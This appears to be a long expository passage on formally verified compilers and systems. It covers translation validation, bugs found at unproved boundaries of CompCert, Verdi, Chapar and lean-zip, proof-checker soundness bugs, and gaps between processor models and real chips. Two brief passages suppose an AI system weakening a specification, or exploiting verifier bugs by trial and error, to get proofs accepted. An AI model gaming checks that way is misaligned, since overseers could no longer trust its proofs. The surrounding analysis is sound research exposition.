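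3. For each function, ask automatic solvers whether any input makes the two graphs give different results.

Suppose the source computes 2x + 2 for an unsigned 32-bit x, and the compiler produces instructions that add one to x and then shift the result left by one bit. The solver searches for a value of x that makes the two results differ. If it proves that none exists, the compiler translated this function correctly.

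Loops take more work because a solver can't unroll one that may run any number of times. The tool looks for a relation between the variables of the two loops and proves by induction that every pass through them preserves it. Nobody has to trust the search, because a separate phase checks whatever it finds (Spinale, 2025, *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story*).

The C graph has an error exit wherever C forbids something, such as dereferencing a null pointer. The comparison assumes that the kernel never takes these exits, which the kernel proof has already established. The two proofs can therefore be combined, even if their shared definition of C differs from the C standard.

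When the kernel was compiled with version 4.5.1 of the standard compiler GCC at its first optimisation level, the tool verified every function that the kernel proof covered. System calls were 15% to 20% slower at this level than at the second, which seL4 usually uses. At the second level, the tool could verify most of the functions without loops. The team later extended the method to 64-bit RISC-V processors. Heiser explains in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* that this was difficult because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the word size.

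Proving a compiler correct takes a lot of work. The proof covers every program the compiler accepts, but each new optimisation needs its own proof. Translation validation works with existing compilers and their optimisations, but it can fail on a correct translation because no program can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent. Validation tools also need maintenance. By September 2025, seL4 and GCC had changed enough that seL4's tool needed updating. Spinale was rewriting it and had finished the checking phase but not the search.

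The better choice depends on the code. Scott and colleagues built their validator for NASA's monitors in just under a year, partly because the generated C code has no loops or recursion. In *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake*, Zhao, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) considered checking each program too fragile. They designed Pancake, a small language for device drivers, and built a verified compiler for it by reusing much of an existing one.

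Leroy describes how to combine the two methods by proving that the validator never accepts a wrong translation. An unverified compiler that outputs only what this validator accepts then gives as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler.

### A chain in nuclear power plants

TELEPERM XS, a platform that the French company Framatome sells for shutting down and controlling nuclear reactors, uses a validator and a verified compiler in sequence. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes the process. Engineers draw a diagram connecting ready-made blocks, chosen from more than 100 types such as adders and switches. A generator turns the diagram into C, and CompCert, the verified compiler, compiles the C for ARM processors.

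Between these two steps, a separate program compares the C code with the diagram. It checks that both contain the same blocks, settings and connections, and that each block runs after the blocks whose outputs it needs. Delay blocks are exempt from the ordering rule because they pass on a value from the previous cycle. Unrelated blocks can run in any order, since the diagram doesn't specify one. The checker shares no code with the generator, so one programming mistake is unlikely to affect both. This link relies on that independence rather than on a machine-checked proof like the one for the CompCert link.

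The generated code copies many small data structures. The OCaml code in CompCert that compiled these copies had no proof and produced slow results. Working in a version of CompCert with more optimisations, Berard and Kreckel replaced this OCaml code with a proved step. They also added an unproved routine that merges neighbouring copies, and a proved checker that validates its output. These changes should make the compiled code faster, and they reduce how much of the compiler must be trusted without proof.

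### One specification for many computers

A chain can also connect one specification to programs on several computers. Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues verified two such systems in *IronFleet*. One keeps copies of a service synchronized across computers using Paxos, a protocol for reaching agreement even if some computers fail. The other is a database that divides its entries among computers.

The chain has three layers. The specification describes the service as if a single machine provided it. The protocol describes the messages the computers exchange and how each computer responds to them. The implementation is the code that runs on each computer. A refinement proof links the protocol to the specification, while the proof about the implementation uses Hoare logic, a method of reasoning about what is true before and after each piece of a program runs.

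This separates two kinds of difficulty. The protocol proof has to cover messages that arrive in any order, but it does not have to cover how the code stores its data. The code proof deals with data structures on one computer at a time. For the database, the refinement also has to recover a single table from entries spread over many machines, including any entries in messages still in transit.

Hawblitzel and colleagues proved liveness as well as safety, and both systems performed competitively with unverified ones.

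### Continuing into the processor

A chain can continue past machine code into the circuit design of the processor that runs it. An earlier project, Lightbulb, connected software to hardware in this way to prove that the combination worked correctly. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) also proved a form of secrecy by showing that the timing of a processor's external signals, measured in clock cycles, reveals nothing about the secret data in certain programs.

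Ordinary refinement can't establish this because of the refinement paradox. A specification of a processor's instructions usually lets the designer choose when the processor responds to an interrupt (a signal that makes it switch to another task), and a valid refinement could base that choice on a secret bit. Granite therefore requires the processor's timing choices to be a function of public information alone. The proof must supply this function, but nobody has to trust it, because the proof fails if the function is unsuitable.

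The specification, or "contract", also states what each instruction may reveal. For example, one multiplier finishes in a single cycle if either number is zero and takes longer otherwise, so the contract allows it to reveal only whether either number is zero.

Lau and colleagues applied this to Salsa20, an encryption program, in two main steps. They used a verified analysis tool to show that, under the contract, nothing the program reveals depends on the key or the message. They used a chain of proofs about the processor to show that its timing depends only on public information and on what the contract allows it to reveal. Together, these results imply that the circuit's timing when it runs this program does not depend on the key or the message.

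Anyone who relies on the processor proof alone must trust the contract, which is about 700 lines long. Once the two proofs are joined, the contract no longer has to be trusted, and the same is true of C in seL4's chain. The remaining trusted base includes the definition of what an attacker can observe, models of the memory and the outside world, Rocq's proof checker, and a 200-line program that writes the circuit out in a standard hardware language. The C compiler doesn't have to be trusted, because the tool analysed the compiled program.

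The joined theorem covers only secrecy. If the contract defined addition wrongly, the processor could contain the same error and encrypt messages incorrectly, but its timing still would not reveal the key.

Connecting the layers also exposed a gap in the contract, which originally treated the address the processor jumps to on an interrupt as secret, although the jump affects what the processor visibly does next. Earlier work on software had the same gap, and Lau and colleagues could not complete the processor proof until they corrected the contract.

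Their processor is simple, with one core, a four-stage pipeline and support for a subset of the RISC-V instructions. The theorem does not cover leaks through power consumption, and the team has not yet tested the circuit as part of a complete system.

### The labour of refinement proofs

Zhao and colleagues put the cost of verifying seL4's C code at $350 a line, or about $3 million for the whole kernel. Verifying their own network card driver took around three person-months, and the person who did it had no previous verification experience. Automatic solvers did much of the proving, and Pancake is much simpler to reason about than C, but a driver is also easier to verify than a kernel. The chain still has a gap because other programs call the driver through several entry points, and the compiler's main theorem covers only one.

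The seL4 figures date from before language models could write long machine-checked proofs, so a similar project would probably need far less human labour today. Finding invariants, which dominated the first seL4 proof, seems particularly suitable for AI because a wrong invariant, like a wrong predicate in CEGAR, doesn't make the result unsound. The Event-B experiments described earlier give some support for this, but they used models much smaller than seL4 and measured completed proofs rather than hours saved.

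People would still need to review changes to the specification. During the first seL4 proof, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one, around half of them only to make verification easier. An AI system with the same freedom could make a proof easier by weakening the abstract specification, and Isabelle would accept the proof.

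## Bugs at the unverified boundaries of verified compilers and systems

Verified software can still fail if something in its trusted base is wrong. Several research groups have looked for such failures by testing verified programs or reading their code. They found dozens of bugs, but almost none in the parts with proofs.

### Testing compilers with random programs

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports on three years of work with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its variables. The team compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differed from the rest, that compiler was almost certainly wrong, since the team never saw two unrelated compilers make the same mistake.

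This method needs programs with only one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of behaviour that it leaves to the compiler, such as the order of evaluating a function's arguments. To avoid programs whose results depend on either, Csmith analyses the code while generating it and adds run-time checks.

The team reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. CompCert was no exception, despite its correctness theorem. One of the programs that it got wrong contained the line

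`return -1 <= (1 && x);`

The expression `1 && x` equals 0 or 1, so −1 is smaller and the function should return 1, but CompCert's version returned 0. The comparison should be signed, and a compiler that treats it as unsigned turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. This bug and five others like it were in CompCert's then-unverified front end, which reads the program text and works out its types.

Two more bugs involved stack frames, the blocks of memory that hold functions' local variables. On PowerPC processors, the instruction that allocates a frame has a 16-bit field for the size, so it can't allocate more than 32,768 bytes, but CompCert put 44,432 in the field. The proof did not rule this out because CompCert's formal model of the processor omitted the limit. CompCert's developers had assumed that the assembler, the separate program that turns assembly text into machine code, would reject sizes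 that were too large, and the assembler did reject this one.

Partly in response to these reports, Leroy extended the proved part of CompCert to cover C's conversions between integer types. By early 2011, Yang and colleagues had spent about six CPU-years testing the development version without finding any wrong code, though they had found some in every other compiler they tested. All the other compilers had bugs in their optimisation passes, but Csmith found none in CompCert's, which are proved correct.

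Regehr, who helped to develop Csmith, later ran two million more random programs through CompCert 2.0 and 2.1. The second million tested a new optimisation, inlining, which replaces a call to a function with the function's own code. The tests found no errors in CompCert's output. GCC and Clang (LLVM's C compiler), with their optimisers switched off, made only one error in the same tests, so a simple unverified compiler can also be very reliable. Regehr's case for CompCert is that it produces faster code than GCC and Clang do without optimisation, and that GCC and Clang would miscompile a few programs in every million with their optimisers on.

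Csmith found programs that made CompCert's back end stop with an internal error. These bugs inconvenience users but don't contradict CompCert's theorem.

### An audit of CompCert

Monniaux and Boulmé examined everything that could make CompCert produce incorrect code despite its proof, and reviewed the bugs found in it and in a fork called CompCert-KVX. None of the bugs was in a proved part. Two were in elaboration, the front-end step that adds types to the parsed program, and both affected only unusual code. One front-end error occurred in a program that had a global array `t` of three bytes and a local array `t` of four, and declared another array with the size of `t`. CompCert looked up the global `t` instead of the local one, so it gave the new array three bytes instead of four.

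Most of the bugs were at the other end of the compiler. CompCert's proof stops at a data structure that lists instructions. Some are real processor instructions, and others are pseudo-instructions that each stand for a sequence of instructions. Unproved code then expands the pseudo-instructions and prints everything as text for the assembler.

One pseudo-instruction copies a block of memory, for example when a program assigns one C structure to another. It expands into a few loads and stores if the block is small and into a loop if it is large. The copying needs scratch registers, which hold temporary values. If a register chosen as scratch space already holds the destination address, writing to it too early would destroy that address, so the expansion has to check for such overlaps. CompCert's check was incorrect on ARM, AArch64, PowerPC and RISC-V. In the affected cases, the program compiled,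 assembled and linked without warning, but the generated code was wrong. The change log (CompCert, 2025) records the fix in version 3.10, from November 2021.

Even printing, which should be simpler because each instruction needs only its name and arguments, has had bugs. CompCert-KVX, which compiles for a processor made by Kalray, printed the instruction "nand" as "and", which gives the opposite result for every bit. The proved part of the compiler had selected the correct instruction, but the assembler accepted the wrong one because it was also valid. The bug went unnoticed for a while because the compiler uses "nand" only for the rare pattern `~(a & b)`. The developers eventually found it by compiling random programs. CompCert itself printed some multiply-and-add instructions with their arguments in the wrong order. It uses these instructions only if the programmer explicitly requests them,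 so few programs would have exposed the mistake.

Some errors had not yet produced wrong code. For each pseudo-instruction, CompCert's formal model lists the registers that the instruction may overwrite, and the proofs assume that all other registers keep their values. On AArch64, ARM and RISC-V, several of these lists were incomplete. This seems to have been harmless because CompCert never kept lasting data in the missing registers. But one of them holds the return address, which is where the processor continues when a function ends.

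Many compilers save the return address to memory at the start of a function and restore it at the end, but skip both steps if the function calls no others. CompCert uses this optimisation only on PowerPC, and only partially. If someone had added it for AArch64 or RISC-V, they could have proved it correct from the incomplete lists. A function containing one of these pseudo-instructions would then have overwritten its return address and jumped to the wrong place. Testing the compiler before that change could not have revealed the problem, because the compiler was still producing correct code.

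CompCert's memory model carries a similar risk. In the model, `malloc`, the C function that requests memory, always succeeds, but on a real computer it can fail. Someone could therefore prove that an optimisation is correct even if it deletes a program's check for that failure. Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no optimisation in CompCert that deletes such checks.

Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs in the steps that translate CompCert from Coq into OCaml, or in the axioms that connect the two. Academic researchers have paid a lot of attention to removing these steps and axioms from the trusted base, but Monniaux and Boulmé suggest that this may not be the most pressing need.

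### Later bugs, and a similar one in CakeML

CompCert's developers have continued to fix errors since the audit, mostly in the same places. The change log includes these:

- Version 3.11 (2022) corrected the model of how RISC-V processors convert "not a number" values, which result from invalid calculations such as 0 divided by 0.
- Version 3.13 (2023) turned off an optimisation in functions that accept a varying number of arguments. If such a function ended by calling another, the list of arguments could go out of scope too early.
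- Version 3.14 (2024) fixed the subtraction instruction that allocates stack frames on Windows, and a mistake in printing the name of one ARM register.

The 2023 bug is the closest to the proofs because it concerned an optimisation. Probably the proof was valid and the formal model left out how long the list of arguments has to last, so programs could still fail.

CompCert 3.17, released in February 2026, includes a fix for type conversions in C's `switch` statement and others for expressions that the compiler evaluates at compile time. A wrong model doesn't always lead to wrong code. In 2019, the CompCert project corrected its models of two processors and explained that the compiler's output had been right all along, but "proved correct against the wrong specification".

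This is a short list of bugs for a compiler in regular use, and it has not deterred the aviation industry. In March 2026, the CompCert project announced that the compiler had qualified for use with a flight computer on ATR 42/72 aircraft, and that developers of critical avionics software could for the first time count the use of a compiler towards certification.

CakeML, a verified compiler for a functional programming language, had a bug similar to the one that caused oversized PowerPC frames. When compiling for MIPS-64 processors, it could use an offset too large for the instruction. Monniaux and Boulmé conclude that people easily forget such limits when they describe a processor formally, and warn that an assembler may not always catch the resulting errors. CakeML generates machine code directly, so it has no separate assembler to catch such errors.

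### Three verified distributed systems

Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in IronFleet's replicated service and two other verified systems, Verdi and Chapar. Verdi implements Raft, which, like Paxos, keeps copies of a service in agreement. Chapar is a database that guarantees causal consistency, meaning roughly that nobody sees an effect without its cause. The researchers read the code, wrote tests and used a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program with unusual inputs and conditions. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols, although they searched specifically for protocol bugs and spent more than eight months on the study.

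Eleven bugs were in the shim layer between the proved code and the operating system, eight of them in Verdi and three in Chapar. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had none there. Most of the eleven came from assuming that networks and disks behave better than they do:

- Verdi saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events. It erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash at the wrong moment lost the data.
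- When Verdi restarted, it treated any failure to open the snapshot as proof that no snapshot existed. A temporary problem, such as too many open files, was enough to make it answer as though nothing had happened before the crash.
- Verdi used line breaks to separate commands but did not check for them in the data that users sent. A user could therefore hide a second command inside the first.
- Chapar sent updates by UDP, a network protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one. In one test, a client could read the reply to a request but not the request itself, which is exactly what causal consistency rules out.

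Chapar's developers responded that the guarantee holds if the network has the properties assumed in the proof. That is true, but the program they built did not run on such a network.

One of the eleven is harder to classify. When a copy of the service falls behind, Verdi's leading server lists the log entries that the copy has missed. The function that does this came from verified Coq code, but the proof did not cover memory use. The function calls itself once for each entry, so if the copy was more than 500,000 requests behind, it ran out of stack memory and crashed the server. As the copy tried again, it could crash the other servers one by one.

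Three bugs were in the verification tools. The first was in IronFleet's package, which included a prover that failed to start because some of its library files were incompatible. The second was in the build tool, which should have reported this failure but stopped reading at a line that gave the number of errors as zero, before the line reporting that the prover had died. The build tool then reported success and built the program, and it would have done the same for a program containing a false assertion. The third bug made a verifier report success if the user interrupted it.

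The last two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the service to carry out each request exactly once. The program discarded duplicate requests, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled this by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers did not consider this a bug because they did not think their proved guarantee included "exactly once", but users of such a service would generally expect it. In Chapar, an example client was meant to check that anyone who can see a post can also see its photo. The check tested the post a second time instead of the photo, so it could never fail.

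For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified distributed systems. Twelve of the 555 bugs were in the protocols. They caution against comparing the totals with those for verified systems, since the unverified systems are larger, do much more and have many more users. Proving the protocols correct would have prevented only about 2% of the sampled bugs. Much would be left to verify, since 41% of the bugs were in local storage and 29% in management tools.

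### A compression program written and proved by AI

In 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, in Lean and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. A program that never changed its input would also satisfy this theorem, but lean-zip has further proofs about its compression method.

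kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude, the AI model doing the testing, would not give up on hearing that the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 malicious files based on known attacks on zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory fault in the proved code. It found two bugs elsewhere.

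The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is too big for a 64-bit number and wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes but treats the array as having room for 2⁶⁴ − 1, so incoming data can overwrite other parts of memory. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the bug, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to then.

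The other bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which had no proofs. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and the parser requested that much memory without checking the recorded size against the size of the file. A tiny file with a recorded size of several exabytes crashed the program. The missing check had also let the impossible size reach the runtime, so one comparison in the parser would have blocked both attacks on lean-zip. Other Lean programs would still have been exposed to the runtime bug.

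### Errors in proof checkers

Proof checkers have bugs as well. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, but think it highly unlikely that anyone would prove a wrong optimisation correct by triggering one accidentally. People can also exploit such bugs deliberately. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous conjecture about whole numbers. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, explains that Lean's kernel had failed to check that part of a data structure came from the right kind of structure, which made it possible to prove anything, including 0 = 1. Nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted the false proof, so having two checkers does not always help. Lean's developers wrote a fix on the day they received the report. The attack required a specially written program running inside Lean,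 but Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, expects AI models to exploit more such bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presents another false proof, which relied on an option that trusts Lean's compiler rather than on a kernel bug. The compiled version of one text-handling function behaved differently from its logical definition. Lean's list of the axioms behind the proof included this trust in the compiler, so a careful reader could have noticed it.

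### How far the evidence goes

The table shows where the bugs were in each study. It leaves out bugs that only made CompCert stop without producing code.

| Study | Proved code | Unproved code | Models and specifications | Tools and runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert (Yang and colleagues) | 0 | 6 | 2 | – |
| CompCert and a fork (Monniaux and Boulmé) | 0 | most, including 2 in the front end | several | 0 |
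| Three distributed systems (Fonseca and colleagues) | 0 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| lean-zip (kirancodes.me) | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |

The eleven bugs in the third row include Verdi's stack overflow. One could reasonably move it to the first column, because the function that crashed came from verified code.

Fonseca and colleagues offer an explanation for the zeros. A single mistake is enough to cause a failure in ordinary code, but proved code fails only if a mistake in the specification or the verifier also hides the mistake in the code.

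These samples are small, however, covering one compiler and its fork, three research prototypes and one compression library. Some of the searches also favoured the boundaries. Monniaux and Boulmé set out to study the unverified parts of CompCert, so they would be expected to find most of the problems there. The Csmith results are better evidence for the proofs. Yang and colleagues designed Csmith to find bugs in optimisation passes, which are verified in CompCert, and it found such bugs in every other compiler they tested.

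Even six CPU-years of testing can cover only a minute fraction of all C programs. In 2011, Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, text strings, unions, recursion or function pointers, so it did not test those features. The lean-zip test looked mainly for crashes and memory faults, and Lean's own safeguards prevent most memory faults even in unverified programs. The result is therefore good evidence for writing such software in Lean, but weaker evidence about the value of lean-zip's proofs.

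It is also unclear how much some of these bugs matter. Donaldson (2026), who has used fuzzing to find bugs in verification tools, is "not fully sold" on the dangers they pose in practice. That doubt seems justified for accidental errors, since an honest developer would have to make a coding mistake that happens to match the tool's bug. The bugs are more worrying if an AI system produces both the code and the proof and is rewarded for getting them accepted, because it could find the bugs by trial and error.

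### Remedies

Some of these problems call for ordinary testing of the unproved parts. Monniaux and Boulmé attribute many of CompCert's printing and expansion errors to a lack of systematic tests for each instruction and each case. Testing every instruction once would probably have caught the "nand" error. *Testing a Formally Verified Compiler* (Monniaux, Gourdin and colleagues, 2023) describes how they combine tests with proofs when they extend CompCert.

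Fonseca and colleagues built a test kit for verified distributed systems. It runs the shim layer without the proved code, which leaves much less to test. The kit checks whether the layer meets the proofs' assumptions, such as that messages arrive intact and that the log survives a crash. Meanwhile, a fuzzer duplicates and reorders messages, interrupts disk writes and makes system calls fail. The kit detects 13 of the 16 bugs, including ten of the eleven in the shim layer. But Fonseca and colleagues designed it after finding those bugs, so it would probably detect a smaller share of the bugs in a new system.

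The kit tests a specification by randomly deleting statements or changing conditions in the program and then running the verifier. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may be missing a requirement. This method rediscovered the "exactly once" problem in IronFleet, but it took an average of 18 to about 8,000 attempts, depending on which function the researchers told it to change. Donaldson considers careful review and testing of specifications more important than ever now that AI writes proofs.

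Verification tools need testing too. One simple test is to give the verifier a false statement and check that verification fails. Build tools should treat anything other than a clear success as a failure, which would have prevented the false reports from IronFleet's tools. Fuzzing can also find bugs in verification tools. Donaldson recounts that Csmith helped find 50 bugs in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs, and that Frama-C revealed bugs in Csmith. Another fuzzer, Equifuzz, found errors in commercial tools that chip designers use to check that a circuit matches its description.

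The alternative is to extend the proofs. CompCert's developers did this for integer conversions and, in 2021, for bit-fields, which pack several small values into one machine word. Until then, an unproved translation had handled bit-fields. Five of the eleven shim-layer bugs concerned communication, and a verified communication library that several projects could share would have prevented them. Proofs can also cover resource limits. IronFleet's developers had proved that every message fits into a UDP packet, while Verdi failed when it tried to send messages that were too large for one.

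Monniaux and Boulmé propose moving the decisions about how to expand CompCert's pseudo-instructions into the proved part of the compiler. The single memory-copy instruction, which unproved code expands in many ways, would be replaced by a separate instruction for each way, with a fixed list of the registers it overwrites. Proved code would choose between them, and the unproved code would only print a fixed sequence, which is much easier to test. The lists of overwritten registers would still need to be right, and no proof inside CompCert can establish that. Monniaux and Boulmé therefore give the highest priority to checking CompCert's description of assembly language against the machines that run the code.

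## How well the lowest-level model fits the real machine

A proof about machine code relies on a formal model of the processor's instruction set, which defines what each instruction does to the registers and memory. The proof applies to a real chip only if the model is a sound abstraction of that chip. Engineers can support this with evidence but can't prove it, so they write the model from the manufacturer's documents and then test it.

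The model can be false, ruling out something the chip does to the registers or memory, and this can undermine any proof that uses it. It can also be incomplete, leaving out some part of the chip, such as the cache. This is harmless as long as the proved property concerns only what the model describes.

### Making a manual executable

Processor manuals describe instructions partly in English and partly in pseudocode, an informal programming notation. Reid (2016), in *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture*, describes a five-year project at Arm to make this pseudocode precise enough for a computer to run. The manuals for Arm's application processors and microcontrollers had over 6,000 pages and 50,000 lines of pseudocode. Correcting the syntax and type errors changed about 12% of the lines. Few of these errors would have confused a human reader, but the pseudocode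 also had gaps. For example, it didn't describe the basic cycle of fetching an instruction, executing it and moving on to the next.

Arm then ran the specification on the tests it uses for its own processors. The tests for 64-bit application processors included over 11,000 programs, which execute 2.5 billion instructions in total. The specification passed every test of ordinary instructions, 99% of the memory tests and 98% of the tests of switching between 32-bit and 64-bit modes. These figures leave out the multiprocessor and debugging tests, which make up almost half of the full suite.

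A failed test does not show where the mistake is. In one case, the English text contradicted the pseudocode. The test originally agreed with the pseudocode, but Arm's simulator followed the English, so someone changed the test to match the simulator. The architects confirmed that the pseudocode was right, and Arm corrected the text, the test and the simulator.

Testing is also a poor way to show that something never happens. In *Formal validation of the Arm v8-M specification*, Reid therefore collected 38 invariants and 23 other properties from the English text of the microcontroller manual and checked them with an automatic solver. The checks found 12 bugs in a specification that Arm had already tested thoroughly. Two were security bugs, and Arm fixed all 12 (Reid 2017, *Who guards the guards?*). In the simplest configuration, one property failed for reasons Reid had not yet worked out,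 and the solver ran out of time on another property and two invariants. The invariants matter more because the other proofs assume them.

### The Sail models

Armstrong and colleagues (2019) translated Arm's specification into Sail, a language for instruction-set models, and wrote models of RISC-V and MIPS processors by hand. Tools can generate both an emulator and definitions for proof assistants such as Rocq from a single Sail model. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) reports that the Sail model of RISC-V later became an official reference, and points out that anyone who uses the Rocq version must also trust the translation from Sail.

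The Sail translation of the Arm specification was good but not perfect. Of the 15,400 Arm tests that Armstrong and colleagues could use, 24 passed on Arm's own model but failed on the Sail version. The Sail model could start a 2016 version of Linux, but newer versions went wrong when switching between programs. A page fault that should have occurred apparently did not, and the team did not know why.

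They also used the model in a proof about how the processor translates virtual addresses into physical ones. An earlier version of their paper, *ISA Semantics for ARMv8-A, RISC-V, and CHERI-MIPS*, reports that this proof exposed a missing byte-order reversal in Arm's specification and several variables that it might use before giving them a value. Arm confirmed these errors.

Many existing proofs use an unofficial model of the processor. CakeML, for instance, used one for Arm processors, and *Taming an Authoritative Armv8 ISA Specification* (2022) explains that the CakeML proofs are valid only if this model agrees with Arm's official one. It is possible to prove that the two agree, because both are mathematical objects.

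### An x86 model tested on real chips

In *sail-x86*, Ueyama and Shinagawa (2026) built an executable specification of Intel's processors from Intel's manual, because Intel had not published a complete one. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 did the translation, and most of the work took about four weeks. The specification has about 28,000 lines and covers 96% of the instructions in the manual.

A language model that misunderstands an instruction could make the same mistake in both the specification and the test. The team therefore took the expected results from real processors, running about 140,000 tests on an AMD chip and 142,000 on an Intel chip. The tests included many unusual inputs but still missed some cases. One instruction was modeled incorrectly only when its destination was a particular register, and the team found this error only after measuring which lines of the machine model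 the tests had never reached.

Booting whole operating systems exposed further errors. When a memory access crossed from one page to the next, the model had translated only the first address and then continued through consecutive physical addresses. The single-instruction tests could not detect this error because they used one simple block of memory, but booting Linux exposed it because Linux places neighbouring virtual pages far apart in physical memory.

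Two of the discrepancies came from Intel's manual. One was in the pseudocode for an instruction that shifts a 32-bit value to the left. In the pseudocode, a shift by zero places wrote nothing, but real chips still write the result, which clears the upper half of the 64-bit register. Intel corrected the pseudocode in June 2026. *Designing a CPU model* (2011) describes an earlier error of this kind in an Arm manual, which researchers found when they tried to start Linux on a simulator built from the manual.

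The other discrepancy concerned instructions that find the first or last 1 in a binary number. Intel's manual leaves the result undefined if the number is zero. The emulator returned zero, and Linux would not start because it relies on the destination register keeping its old value. AMD's manual guarantees this, and both tested chips do it, so Ueyama and Shinagawa changed the model to match. The change is sensible for running Linux but riskier for proofs, because the new definition covers only one of the values that "undefined" allows, and Intel has not promised that its future chips will produce it.

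Less thoroughly tested descriptions can contain cruder mistakes. *InSPECtor* (2026) examined descriptions of Arm and RISC-V processors written in another language, SLEIGH. For several Arm instructions, the description used "or" where the chip computes "exclusive or", which gives a different result when both input bits are 1.

### A compiler's model of a load that cannot fail

A model can also be wrong when it seems to follow the manual exactly. Monniaux and Boulmé describe an example from CompCert-KVX, a compiler for Kalray's processor. The processor has a speculative load instruction, which reads memory without stopping the program if the address is invalid. A compiler can use it to fetch a value before the program has established that it needs the value. According to the processor's documentation, the instruction returns 0 if the address is invalid, and it did the same in the formal model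 of the assembly language.

An "invalid" address means different things on the chip and in CompCert. On the chip, an address is invalid if the page tables do not allow access to it. In CompCert, memory consists of separate blocks, and any address outside them is invalid. A block usually fills only part of a page, so an address just past the block's end is invalid in CompCert but valid on the chip.

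| Address | Result in the model | Result on the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a block | the stored value | the stored value |
| Just past the block, on the same page | 0 | whatever is stored there |
| On a page that the program may not access | 0 | 0 |

The model is wrong about the case in the second row. The compiler's proofs did not reveal this because its intermediate languages treated the result of such a load as "undefined", which allows any value, including 0, so the step to assembly was a valid refinement. Someone could have added an optimisation that relied on the 0, proved it correct, and produced programs that failed on the real chip. Monniaux and Boulmé do not report that this happened. The developers fixed the model by making the assembly-level result "undefined" as well, which covers whatever the chip returns.

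### Spectre

The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, exploit the way fast processors guess what a program will do next. Suppose a program checks that an index i lies within an array, reads the value at position i, and uses that value to choose an entry in a second table. An attacker can proceed as follows:

1. Supply valid indices until the processor learns to expect that the check will succeed.
2. Supply an index that points past the array to a secret byte. Before the check is complete, the processor reads the secret and fetches the corresponding table entry.
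3. The check fails, and the processor discards the results. The registers and memory are as if the reads had never happened, but the table entry is still in the cache.
4. Measure how long it takes to read each table entry. The fast one reveals the secret.

An ordinary instruction-set model leaves out caches, speculation and timing. It still predicts the final registers and memory correctly, so these omissions do not affect proofs that a program computes the right result. However, a correct proof that the program leaks nothing through registers or memory does not rule out an attacker learning the secret through timing.

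Some models include assumptions about timing, and these can be false. Constant-time code relies on the assumption that only branches, memory addresses and the inputs of certain slow instructions affect timing. Spectre breaks this assumption, because instructions that the processor later discards also affect the cache. In a simpler example from Lau and colleagues, the verified cryptographic library HACL* assumes that multiplying integers always takes the same time, but on some Arm and older Intel-compatible processors the time depends on the numbers.

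### Rowhammer

Rowhammer breaks the assumption that memory changes only when a program writes to it, so the model is false even for registers and memory. A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge, which leaks and needs regular refreshing. Repeatedly reading the same rows can drain the charge in neighbouring rows so quickly that bits flip before the next refresh. In 2014, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Intel reported such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.

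Rowhammer can affect any property that depends on memory, and isolation between programs is especially vulnerable. In 2015, Google researchers used it in an ordinary program to take control of a Linux machine by flipping bits in the page tables, which determine what memory each program may use. A kernel can be vulnerable to this attack even if it has a valid proof that no program can change these tables.

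### Errata and faulty chips

Manufacturers publish lists of known design errors, called errata. *Herding Cats* (2013) reports tests of Arm chips in which a core that read the same memory location twice could get a new value first and then an older one. Arm acknowledged this as a bug in its Cortex-A9 cores, so a model that follows the manual is false for those chips. The bug threatens proofs about programs that use shared memory to communicate between cores, which most of the models above do not describe. It does not threaten proofs about a program running alone on one core.

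Other errors affect only individual chips. A worn or badly made core may occasionally compute a wrong result without signalling a fault, which engineers call silent data corruption. In 2021, Google engineers reported finding a few such cores per several thousand machines. In 2023, researchers at Alibaba reported a rate of 3.61 faulty processors per 10,000 after testing more than a million.

Engineers at Facebook traced some missing files to a core that computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. The same fault made some files appear to have size zero, so the software skipped them. The instruction-set model can describe the design correctly and still be wrong about that one core, and testing the model on other chips of the same design will not reveal the error. Any property that depends on the computation can fail on that core, including functional correctness.

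### Richer models and their cost

Adding caches and branch prediction to the model in response to Spectre would make it much longer and limit it to one chip design. A leakage contract, like the one in Granite, is a compromise that keeps the instruction-level model and adds only a list of the events that may influence timing.

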